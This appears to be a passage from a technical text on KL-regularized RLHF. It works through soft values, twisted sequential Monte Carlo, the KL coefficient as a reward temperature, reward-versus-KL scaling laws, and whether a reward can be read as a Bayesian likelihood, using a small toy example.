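The last term is the same for every prefix of a given prompt, so a tuned model and its untuned base together give an estimate of every prefix's value, up to this constant. In the toy example, the two models' probabilities for the opening *b* are 0.597 and 0.200, and the log of their ratio is 1.094. Adding the constant, 1.183, gives a value of 2.277. The identity holds exactly only if training has reached π*, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close training has come to it.

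### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues use learned values to guide sampling while correcting for errors in those values. They build on sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling sequences one step at a time. It extends many partial samples in parallel, gives each a weight, and at each step clones the promising ones and drops others. They use a "twist" function ψ(s), which estimates exp(V(s)/β) up to a constant, to identify promising partial responses.

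Suppose we start 1,000 responses from the toy base model. About 800 start with *a* and 200 with *b*. With β = 1 and the exact values, each *a* gets a weight of exp(0.497) = 1.64 and each *b* a weight of exp(2.277) = 9.75. Resampling 1,000 times in proportion to these weights leaves about 403 that start with *a* and 597 with *b*.

The base model then writes the second token. Of the 597, about 567 become ba and 30 become bb. We weight each response by exp(r) divided by the weight already used, which is 0.76 for ba and 5.60 for bb. The weighted totals are 430 and 167, in the same proportions as under π*. If we had drawn complete responses and weighted them only at the end, the same 1,000 attempts would have produced about 10 copies of bb rather than 30, and the estimate would have been noisier.

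The final weights use the actual reward and divide out the twist. A poor twist therefore makes the method less efficient, but the estimate of Z is still correct on average, and the samples approach π* as the number of parallel responses grows. Controlled decoding does not make this correction, so errors in its scorer change the distribution it samples from.

The sampler can also draw each token with probability proportional to π₀(v|s)·ψ(sv) instead of from the base model, which amounts to applying the next-token formula with learned values. If the values are exact, all the weights are equal and a single response is already a perfect sample. On the toxic stories, this method needed orders of magnitude fewer parallel responses than sampling from the base model, and resampling no longer made much difference.

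Zhao and colleagues also measure how close any sampler is to π*, which requires log Z. Averaging the log of the estimates of Z from ordinary runs gives a lower bound on log Z, and including one exact sample from the target in each run gives an upper bound. In the toy example, log Z is 1.18. With a single response per run, the lower bound is the average reward under the base model, 0.72, and the upper bound is the average reward under π*, 1.78. Using more responses per run brings the bounds closer together. Because the upper bound requires an exact sample, it is available mainly for targets where rejection sampling is feasible.

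### Learning the values

Training a value network means making it satisfy the identities above. Soft Q-learning minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, with the value of a finished response set to its reward.

Path-consistency losses, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a longer stretch of tokens. If s′ extends s by any number of tokens, multiplying the next-token formulas along the way gives

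$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s'|s)}{\pi_0(s'|s)}=V(s')-V(s)$$

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, and minimizing it trains both the policy and the value network. A reward at the end of a response can then influence early prefixes without passing through every token in between. Both identities hold for any response, so training can reuse old data or text from other models.

Zhao and colleagues propose a contrastive method instead. For each prefix length, it minimizes the KL divergence from the distribution of prefixes under π* to the distribution that the current twist implies. It raises the twist on prefixes of good samples from the target and lowers it on prefixes to which the current twist gives too much probability. An older method, FUDGE, trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will meet a condition.

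They compared these with two ways of training the language model itself. PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, minimizes KL(π‖π*), and DPG, a relative of the generative distributional control from the previous section, minimizes KL(π*‖π). The tasks were to write toxic stories with the small story model, to write one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and to write 15 tokens leading to a given ending with the story model. The table shows KL(π‖π*) in nats, so lower is better.

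| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.93 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.35 |
| FUDGE twist | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.93 |
| DPG, trained model | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.27 |
| PPO, trained model | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.37 |

Soft Q-learning, the most direct use of the Bellman equation, did worse than the contrastive method on all three tasks. PPO was closest on toxic stories by this measure, which is the one it minimizes. With the order of the distributions reversed, PPO's divergence on that task rose to 1.32 and the contrastive method's fell to 1.07, which suggests that PPO gave too little probability to some of the responses in π*. On infilling, where exact samples from the target were available for training, DPG was best in both directions. The models were small and the texts short, so the ranking may not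 carry over to longer responses, where the value of an early prefix depends on many more possible completions.

Some recent work returns to a local target because the exact values take so much computation. Zhang's method trains tool-using agents, whose runs can last minutes, on data from slightly out-of-date copies of the model. The KL penalty measures distance from the copy that generated the data. Fitting the tilt over whole responses would require log Z for every prompt and copy, which can't be computed from a single run.

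Tilting each token by its advantage, the average reward after the token minus the average reward after its prefix, avoids this. In Zhang's regression, the unknown constant at each prefix becomes β times the KL divergence between the copy's next-token distribution and the current model's. This can be computed directly from the two distributions, so training needs only one run per prompt and no value network. However, each update moves the model toward the local tilt, which uses the average reward in place of the soft value.

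## The KL coefficient as a temperature on the reward

The tilted optimum depends on the reward only through r/β, so β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. The log-odds between two responses show this:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the prior and the second from the evidence. Each point of reward adds 1/β nats. In the toy example, bb starts 3.91 nats behind aa, but its reward is four points higher. At β = 2 those points add 2 nats, so bb stays behind. At β = 1 they add 4 nats, so bb becomes slightly more likely than aa. At β = 0.5 they add 8 nats, which makes bb about sixty times as likely as aa.

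### Between the base model and the best response

The table shows the toy optimum for several values of β. The last column is the variance of the reward under π*.

| β | aa | ab | ba | bb | Average reward | KL from π₀ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.047 | 1.15 | 0.115 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 1.78 | 0.595 | 1.48 |
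| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 3.31 | 2.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.006 | 0.993 | 3.99 | 4.55 | 0.03 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.61 | 0 |

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to one for every response, so the optimum is close to the base model π₀. When β is close to zero, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. The ratio of any other response's probability to the best response's is their ratio under π₀ times exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward, and this factor goes to zero as β shrinks.

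The "best" response means the one with the highest reward in the base model's support. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to π₀. For example, if ba also had a reward of 4, the limit would be 95% ba and 5% bb. At β = 0, any mixture of the two is optimal.

The rarer the best response is, the smaller β must be for that response to become the most likely. In the toy example, bb overtakes ba when 2/β exceeds log 19, or β is below 0.68. A response that is 30 nats less likely than another but has a reward one point higher overtakes it only when β is below 1/30.

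Every average reward between the base model's average and the maximum corresponds to exactly one β, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves for image generators. In the toy example, the tilted policy reaches an average of 3 at β ≈ 0.57 with a divergence of 2.28 nats, and no policy can reach that average with less divergence. The earlier lower bound of 1.82 nats was correct but loose because it used the β = 1 tilt.

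### The variance identity

Lowering β always raises the average reward, unless all the responses in the support have the same reward. To prove this, write η for 1/β and differentiate the formula for π* with respect to η. Both the exponential and the normalizer change, and the result is

$$\frac{d\pi^*(y|x)}{d\eta}=\pi^*(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\big)$$

Responses with above-average rewards gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by r and summing over responses gives the change in the average reward:

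$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{d\eta}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]^2=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)$$

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the same identity from log Z, whose first and second derivatives with respect to η are the mean and variance of the reward.

As β decreases, the variance in the table rises and then falls. At β = 2, few responses are bb. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the model divides most of its answers between ba and bb, so a lot of probability can still move from ba to bb, which has a much higher reward. By β = 0.25, nearly every response is already bb.

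The KL divergence rises at the rate η·Var(r). Dividing one rate by the other shows that an extra nat of divergence buys 1/η = β points of reward, which is exactly the price the objective puts on it. *BRAT* (2026) adds up both rates, starting from the base model at η = 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\int_0^{1/\beta}\mathrm{Var}_\eta(r)\,d\eta,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)=\int_0^{1/\beta}\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_\eta(r)\,d\eta$$

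The gain also has an exact formula without an integral. Since log(π*/π₀) equals r/β − log Z, its average under π* minus its average under π₀ is the gain divided by β. The first average is KL(π*‖π₀) and the second is −KL(π₀‖π*), so the gain is β times the sum of the two divergences. In the toy example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.595 and 0.463 nats, and their sum, 1.058, matches the gain from 0.72 to 1.78.

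In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this formula and rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the base model, between r and exp(r/β)/Z. This lets them predict the gain at any β from base-model samples before training. But at small β, a few rare responses dominate the estimate, as they dominate the soft value.

### Tilting twice

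Suppose we tilt the base model with coefficient β₁ and then use the result as the base model for a second round with the same reward and coefficient β₂. The exponentials multiply, so the final model is π₀·exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂), normalized. The inverse temperatures add:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

Two rounds at β = 1, with the optimum of the first as the prior for the second, therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.5. The repeated updates of Rawlik and colleagues follow the same rule, so n rounds at β give the same result as one round at β/n. If one copy of the evidence has likelihood exp(r), then 1/β is the number of copies, which need not be a whole number.

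The rule is a special case of a general fact about exponential families, which are sets of distributions indexed by parameters that multiply fixed functions in an exponent. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that tilting a member of such a family by a weighted sum of those functions gives another member, with the weights added to its parameters. The optima for different β form an exponential family whose fixed function is the reward.

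*GIFT* uses a stronger version of the rule to divide training between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If π₁ is the optimum for inverse temperature η₁, with normalizer Z₁, then for every distribution q

$$(\eta_1+\eta_2)\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log Z_1+\Big\{\eta_2\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_1)\Big\}$$

This follows from substituting the formula for π₁ into the last KL term. The two objectives differ by a constant, so a second stage that starts from π₁ ranks all policies as a single long stage would. In the toy example, log Z for β = 0.5 is 3.76, the sum of 1.18 from the first stage and 2.58 from the second. The argument fails if the first stage uses an infinite inverse temperature, because every response but one then has zero probability, which no later stage can raise.

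The rule also lets one trained model stand in for others. Raising the ratio π*/π₀ to a power λ multiplies the inverse temperature by λ, as *DreOPD* (2026) shows for image models, so the base model and the optimum for one β determine the optimum for every β:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_0}\right)^{\lambda}$$

This is exact for whole responses. Applying it token by token is only an approximation, because the correct next-token probabilities depend on soft values, which do not scale in proportion to λ. Extrapolating the toy optimum from β = 1 to β = 0.5 token by token gives bb a probability of 0.67 instead of the correct 0.69. Diffusion models have the same problem. Classifier-free guidance, a common way of making an image match its caption, amplifies the caption's effect at each noise level, but Lu points out that the result matches the corresponding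 tilt of the finished images only at a strength of one.

### The square-root law

How much reward does a given divergence buy? There is a simple answer if the rewards of the base model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

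The tilt moves the whole bell curve to the right by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The variance is σ² at every β, so the two integrals are easy. The gain in average reward is σ²/β, and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}$$

Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. With σ = 1, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to β = 0.22 and gives a gain of 4.47 points. Only about one base-model response in 250,000 would score that far above the base model's mean.

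The law holds approximately for any bounded reward when β is large. The reward's variance is then close to its value under π₀, so the KL divergence is about that variance divided by 2β². *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) includes this approximation. At β = 10 in the toy example, it gives 0.0035 nats, and the true value is 0.0037.

At smaller β, the law depends on how common very high rewards are. If they are no more common than in a normal distribution, the law becomes an upper bound on the gain. Formally, this means the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, so that log E[exp(λ(r − μ))] under π₀ is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then implies that λ times the gain is at most KL + λ²σ²/2, and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/σ gives a gain of at most σ·√(2·KL). *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives this bound and shows that, after subtracting the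 KL penalty, it peaks at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), as in the normal case. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), no algorithm can exceed this bound, but a base model with a heavier upper tail of rewards can raise it.

The σ here is not always the standard deviation of the reward. The toy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.84, which would give a gain of 2.01 under the square-root law at a divergence of 2.87 nats. The actual gain at β = 0.5 is 2.59, because bb is rare and its reward is far above the rest.

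With exponential tails, where each extra point of reward makes a response rarer by a constant factor, the gain eventually grows in proportion to the KL divergence. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 10 nats raises the expected reward by 12.6 points, compared with 4.47 for a normal distribution. With still heavier tails, Z is infinite at every β and there is no optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty guarantees good results if the errors in the reward model are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Lowering the temperature slowly does not help when the errors are heavy-tailed.

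### Measurements of reward against KL

The best-known measurement predates this theory. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence during training and found roughly straight lines that were roughly parallel across model sizes. Korbak and colleagues later listed this pattern among the things their Bayesian account did not explain.

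Bai and colleagues proposed a local explanation for the linear relation between reward and √KL. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change because the starting model has not yet been optimized for reward. The reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL. They suggested that most of RLHF training stays in this small-change regime, and guessed that this linear relation might be an upper bound. Later proofs support that guess for sub-Gaussian rewards.

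These lines provide little evidence about the tilted optimum, though. The KL coefficient was only 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. The points on their lines are snapshots of a model partway through training to maximize reward, and each could lie well below the best reward available at its divergence.

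Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score grew roughly linearly with √KL at large divergences, though they could not find a formula that fitted it well. The fixed model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed d·(a − b·log d), where d is √KL and a and b are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes win rates after direct preference optimization and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

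Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N (called best-of-K in the previous section). With normal rewards, best-of-N gains nearly as much as the square-root law allows for its KL. Its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N when no rewards tie, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the maximum for any policy at 5.9 nats is 3.44.

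Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with their exact limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to that limit, while two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell substantially short. They present their formula as disproving the √KL scaling. The scaling does not hold for rewards in general, but the two formulas agree for normal rewards because both divergences are then σ²/(2β²).

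*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained models with a range of KL coefficients and found that reward did not rise steadily with the final KL divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The variance identity guarantees that reward rises with KL divergence only for the exact optimum.

### Sampling temperature

Users of language models already know a different temperature. Sampling at temperature T means dividing the logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, by T. A temperature below one makes likely tokens even likelier, whether or not they are any good. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, put the two temperatures into one family:

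$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)^{\alpha}\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here 1/α is a sampling temperature for whole responses and β is the temperature on the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* studies the same family and calls its members tempered and tilted. With α = 0 the prior is uniform, and a negative α favours responses to which the base model assigns low probability. KL-regularized training has α = 1, so the prior is raised to the first power, as in Bayes' rule.

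The toy example shows how differently they act:

| Distribution | α | 1/β | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| Base model at T = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.239 | 0.096 | <0.001 |
| π* for β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 |
| π* for β = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 |
| π* for β = 1, at T = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.079 | 0.209 | 0.619 | 0.094 |

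Cooling the base model lowers its average reward from 0.72 to 0.43 because its most likely response has the lowest reward. Cooling the trained model squares π*, which doubles the weight of both the reward and the prior, so bb becomes less likely instead of more likely. Moving the prior into the reward and then halving the weight on entropy has the same effect.

The α in this formula applies to whole responses, which has a different effect from lowering the temperature token by token. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling from the toy base model gives ba a probability of 0.059, compared with 0.096 in the table. The base model is nearly certain how to continue after an opening *b*, which makes ba relatively likely as a whole response, but this doesn't affect the probability of the first token in token-by-token sampling.

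A training setup can use both temperatures at once. Before training, Ziegler and colleagues divided the base model's logits by 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the task. They used the resulting model as π₀, so their KL penalty measured divergence from a prior that was already sharper than the pretrained model.

Mittal and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with different settings in this family. On one benchmark, putting more weight on the reward improved accuracy and made training more stable. Training a model to produce the base model's most likely response, with no task reward, was unstable. Under this objective, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 500 problems peaked at 63.5% and ended at 19.6%, while training on correctness alone ended at 66.9%. They attribute the drop to length, because the most likely responses tend to be short and a reward for correctness does not favor short responses.

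### Choosing β when the reward has no fixed scale

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling both β and every reward leaves π* unchanged, so the coefficient of 0.001 used by Bai and colleagues cannot be compared directly with the 0.1 used by Ziegler and colleagues for news summaries. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward, so that a one-point difference means people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. On that scale, setting β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by the odds that people prefer it. Whether this makes 1 the statistically right value is disputed.

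Ziegler and colleagues instead rescaled each reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's responses, so their β is in units of standard deviations. Under the square-root law with σ = 1, a coefficient of 0.1 gives a divergence of 50 nats, and the 0.03 they used for summaries of Reddit posts gives 556 nats. Real rewards are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far into the tail, so the law is only a rough guide at these settings.

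Normalizing rewards over all prompts together still leaves the spread of rewards different from prompt to prompt. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy moves 8 nats from the reference on a prompt whose rewards have σ = 2, but only half a nat on one with σ = 0.5. A single β therefore changes the model most on prompts where rewards differ most between responses, whether or not those differences are accurate.

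Changing the shape of the reward also changes the effect of β. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes rewards through a log-sigmoid, which flattens high scores so that the model gains little from improving an already good response. Reaching the same KL divergence then required a smaller β. The variance identity explains why. The same transformation cuts the variance of the toy rewards from 0.70 to 0.06, so each increase in 1/β moves the model much less.

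One way to avoid the problem of scale is to choose the divergence and let β follow. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β and different random seeds ended at quite different divergences. At each step they compared the current KL divergence with a target and adjusted β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

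The clip function limits the error to 20% in either direction, so β changes by at most 2% per step. With the target of 10 nats used for the task of writing positive text, a model at 12 nats has its coefficient raised by 2%, and a model at 9 nats has it lowered by 1%. The direction of the correction is always right for the exact optimum, since a larger β means a smaller divergence, but it can be wrong during training. The divergence is zero before training, so the controller starts by lowering β, halving it in about 34 steps, even if the original value would eventually have given the right divergence.

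*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each training example. It applies the extrapolation rule to the current and base models to estimate what a model trained with a slightly different β would predict, then picks β for that example. This requires no extra passes through the base model because direct preference optimization already computes the base model's probabilities.

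According to the RLHF Book lecture, open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero. In its development, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

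## Can a reward be a likelihood? Objections and replies

In Bayes' rule, a likelihood is the probability of an observation under a hypothesis. The lamp's owner had an observation (a dead radio), three hypotheses about its cause, and some idea of how often each cause would silence a radio. In the formula for π*, exp(r/β) takes the place of those probabilities, but r is only a score from a checker or from a network that imitates people's choices. Someone can accept every derivation so far and still doubt that training on such a score amounts to learning from evidence.

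### Scores with no ceiling

A probability cannot exceed one, so exp(r/β) can be the probability that a response is "optimal" only if no reward is positive. Korbak and colleagues assume that none is, and the usual remedy for other rewards is to subtract the maximum. The meaning of "optimal" then depends on which other responses exist. In the toy example with β = 1, bb has the highest reward, 4, so it is optimal with probability 1. Suppose the base model also has a fifth response, with a reward of 6 and a probability of one in a million. The probability that bb is optimal falls to exp(−2) = 0.135, although its reward is unchanged. The share of base-model responses that count as optimal falls from 6.0% to 0.8%. The tilted optimum hardly changes, because it gives the new response a probability of only about 0.01%.

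Some rewards have no maximum to subtract. If rewards follow a normal distribution, some responses have exp(r/β) above one whatever constant we subtract from r, so the optimality variable cannot be defined. Z is still finite, and π* still exists at every β.

Statisticians can reply that rescaling a likelihood doesn't change the posterior. If the lamp's owner halved all three of her probabilities for a dead radio, the evidence would halve too and her conclusions would stay the same. For a continuous measurement, the likelihood is a probability density, which can exceed one. A thermometer with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees has a peak density of about 4. Only likelihood ratios affect a posterior, and the ratio exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) stays the same when a constant is subtracted from every reward. This answers the objection for π*. However, exp(r/β) so far describes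 only an invented variable, not a real measurement like the thermometer's reading.

### Updating without an observation

Nobody ever sees that O = 1. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a way to update beliefs that does not need a probability for the observation. Suppose a researcher wants to learn the median income in a town from a few interviews. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the answers under each possible median, and for that she needs a model of the whole distribution of incomes. Most of that model doesn't interest her, and any part of it could be wrong. She can easily say how badly a candidate median θ fits an income x, though, because the median is the number with the smallest average distance |θ − x|. Bissiri and colleagues argue that she can use this loss l(θ,x) where the log-likelihood would normally go:

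$$\pi(\theta\,|\,x)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\big(-w\,l(\theta,x)\big)$$

Here π(θ) is her prior and w is a positive weight. They derive the exponential by choosing the new belief distribution that minimizes the sum of two terms, the average loss under it and its distance from the prior. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same beliefs as updating on both together, and they prove that the distance must then be the KL divergence. Minimizing the sum then gives the formula. If the loss is minus the log of a known probability and w = 1, the result is Bayes' rule.

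If we replace the weighted loss with −r/β and the prior with the base model, the total loss becomes −J/β. KL-regularized training is therefore a generalized Bayesian update, as Fan also calls it. The framework also covers information that is not a random event. One example is an expert's statement that θ is close to zero. Nobody can say how probable this statement was for each value of θ, but a loss such as wθ² can express it. A reward model is similar because it scores how good responses are but gives no probability of producing those scores.

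The framework requires a finite normalizer, which the earlier conditions on Z ensure. Adding the two losses also assumes that the new information is independent of whatever produced the prior. In RLHF, this assumption is doubtful if the reward model started as a pretrained language model, because its scores may partly repeat what the base model already contains.

The most important requirement is an unknown quantity to have beliefs about. The town has a median income whether or not anyone knows it, and with enough interviews the researcher's beliefs settle on it. In the toy example, the base model's probability of 0.50 for aa is how often it writes aa, not the probability that aa is the best response. One could treat the best response as the unknown quantity and use π₀ as the prior, but the base model's frequencies are a poor substitute for anyone's beliefs about which response is best. *Correcting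 Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) comes closer to the case of a language model, because it applies the framework to decisions instead of parameters and uses the term "decision belief distribution". A response is also a decision, and on this reading π* represents how strongly the prior and the reward together support each response.

This objection does not arise for some rewards. In Korbak and colleagues' example, r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. A reader not taking offence is a real event, and at β = 1 the update is ordinary conditioning on it.

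#### The weight on the loss

The generalized update does not determine w, which plays the role of 1/β. Bissiri and colleagues point out that one can multiply either cost by an arbitrary factor. When the loss comes from a probability model, the model fixes the weight, but a loss such as |θ − x| has no natural scale. They suggest several ways to choose w without recommending one above the others, including setting it subjectively as a temperature, treating it as another unknown with its own prior, and deciding how many observations the prior is worth.

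Another of their methods chooses the weight so that the weighted loss and log(π₀(top)/π₀(y)) have the same average under the prior, where "top" is the most probable value. In the toy example, the loss 4 − r averages 3.28 under the base model and the log ratio averages 0.376. The weight is then 0.115, which means β ≈ 8.7, and the probability of bb rises only from 1.0% to 1.4%. With a uniform prior, the log ratio is always zero and so is the weight, so Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the method in that case.

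They also suggest asking someone how far an observation should shift the odds between two values. They used this approach to group southern US states by their Republican vote share in presidential elections, and two reasonable sets of answers gave weights of 0.0036 and 0.0012. They describe the weight as quite stable, but a factor of three is a big difference for a language model. In the toy example, reducing β from 1 to 1/3 raises the probability of bb from 17% to 95%.

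*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the weight must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its probabilistic meaning. Developers usually choose β by looking at how the trained model behaves. In that case, KL-regularized training is still a legitimate generalized update, but a probability of 17% for bb does not measure anyone's degree of belief.

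### Picking from a pool

The observed data in RLHF are annotators' choices between pairs of responses, and the Bradley–Terry model gives those choices a proper likelihood. The unknown is the reward function r, and the likelihood is a product of factors σ(r(y) − r(y′)), one for each comparison in which an annotator preferred y to y′. No factor has the form exp(r(y)). Critics can therefore say that RLHF uses a real likelihood when it fits the reward model, but that exponentiating the fitted reward afterwards is a separate step with no statistical justification.

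The comparisons also determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves π* unchanged but multiplies the normalizer Z by e^(c/β). In the optimality-variable reading, the normalizer is p(O = 1), the probability that a base-model response counts as optimal, so no number of comparisons can determine this probability. The constant does cancel in the ratio of two base models' normalizers, called a Bayes factor, if the same reward model scores their responses to the same prompt. For example, a base model that gave each of the four toy responses a probability of one quarter would have Z = 16.4 instead of 3.27, so it would have about five times the evidence whatever the constant.

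The Bradley–Terry model itself suggests a better event than O. It extends naturally to larger sets. A rater who sees N responses picks the i-th with probability exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all N. Suppose the N responses are independent samples from the base model. Any one of them is y with probability π₀(y), and the rater then picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{r_j}}\;\approx\;\frac{e^{r(y)}}{N\,Z}$$

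The approximation holds for large N because the sum is then close to NZ, where Z is the average of exp(r) under the base model. Multiplying by π₀(y), and by N because any of the N samples could be the one picked, gives π₀(y)·exp(r(y))/Z, so the rater's pick follows π* at β = 1.

The pool has to be fairly large. In the toy example, the pick is bb only 1.9% of the time with two samples, about 7% with ten, and about 15% with a hundred, compared with 16.7% in the limit.

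This reading answers most of the earlier objections. The observation is that a rater picked this response, which is a possible event. Its probability is below one without subtracting a maximum, and any constant added to the rewards cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The reading also sets β to 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, because the evidence is a single pick. For β = 0.1, raters would have to prefer a response that is one point better 99.995% of the time, but the model fitted to their real choices predicts 73%. Alternatively, β = 0.1 could come from ten rounds of picking, each with a large pool made up of the previous round's picks, which is the repeated evidence described in the last section.

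This interpretation assumes that raters treat each copy of a response as a separate candidate, which pairwise comparisons don't test. The prior enters only because a common response then has more chances to be picked. A hundred samples from the toy base model, for example, contain about fifty copies of aa. A sensible rater would look at each of the four different responses once. If she then chose among them with probabilities proportional to exp(r), she would pick bb 83% of the time, and the base model's frequencies would have no influence.

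The rule also needs a particular kind of noise. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if a rater perceives each response's reward plus a random error from the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential. Normally distributed errors give almost the same predictions for pairs, so we could hardly distinguish the two kinds of rater by comparing pairs, but the predictions differ for pools. With normal errors, as the pool grows without limit, the rater's pick among the four toy responses becomes bb every time, because large errors are too rare to make up for a lower reward.

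Even if both assumptions hold, the resulting distribution of picks includes the raters' mistakes. Under π*, the toy model answers aa 15% of the time because raters would sometimes pick aa from a large pool. The pool therefore provides a real event for the Bayesian reading at β = 1, but it isn't a reason to want a model that reproduces such picks. Whether we should want one depends on whether an assistant should sample its answers at all.

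### What the posterior leaves out

Bayes' rule revises beliefs about how things are. The reward in RLHF expresses what people like, and tilting uses the two in the same way. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this mixture in a simpler setting, the training of a model that predicts a yes/no outcome. Suppose a test gives a patient a 10% chance of a disease, and leaving a sick patient untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. The best decision is to treat anyone whose chance is at least 10%. One can train the model to report honest probabilities and apply that threshold afterwards, or build the preference into training by giving errors on sick patients nine times the weight. A model trained in the second way reports

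$$s(q)=\frac{w_1\,q}{w_1\,q+w_0\,(1-q)}$$

where q is the honest probability and w₁ and w₀ are the weights for sick and healthy patients. For this patient the report is 50%. The weights have multiplied the odds of disease by nine, exactly as a piece of evidence nine times likelier among sick patients would have done. But the patient is no more likely to be ill than before.

The tilted optimum makes a response more likely because people want it, using the same arithmetic as an update on new facts. The formula is still correct, and someone who keeps the distinction between preference and evidence in mind can still call the result a posterior over responses. But π* can't be read as a model's improved opinion about the world. If a reward model favours confident answers, tilting makes them more common without making them better supported.

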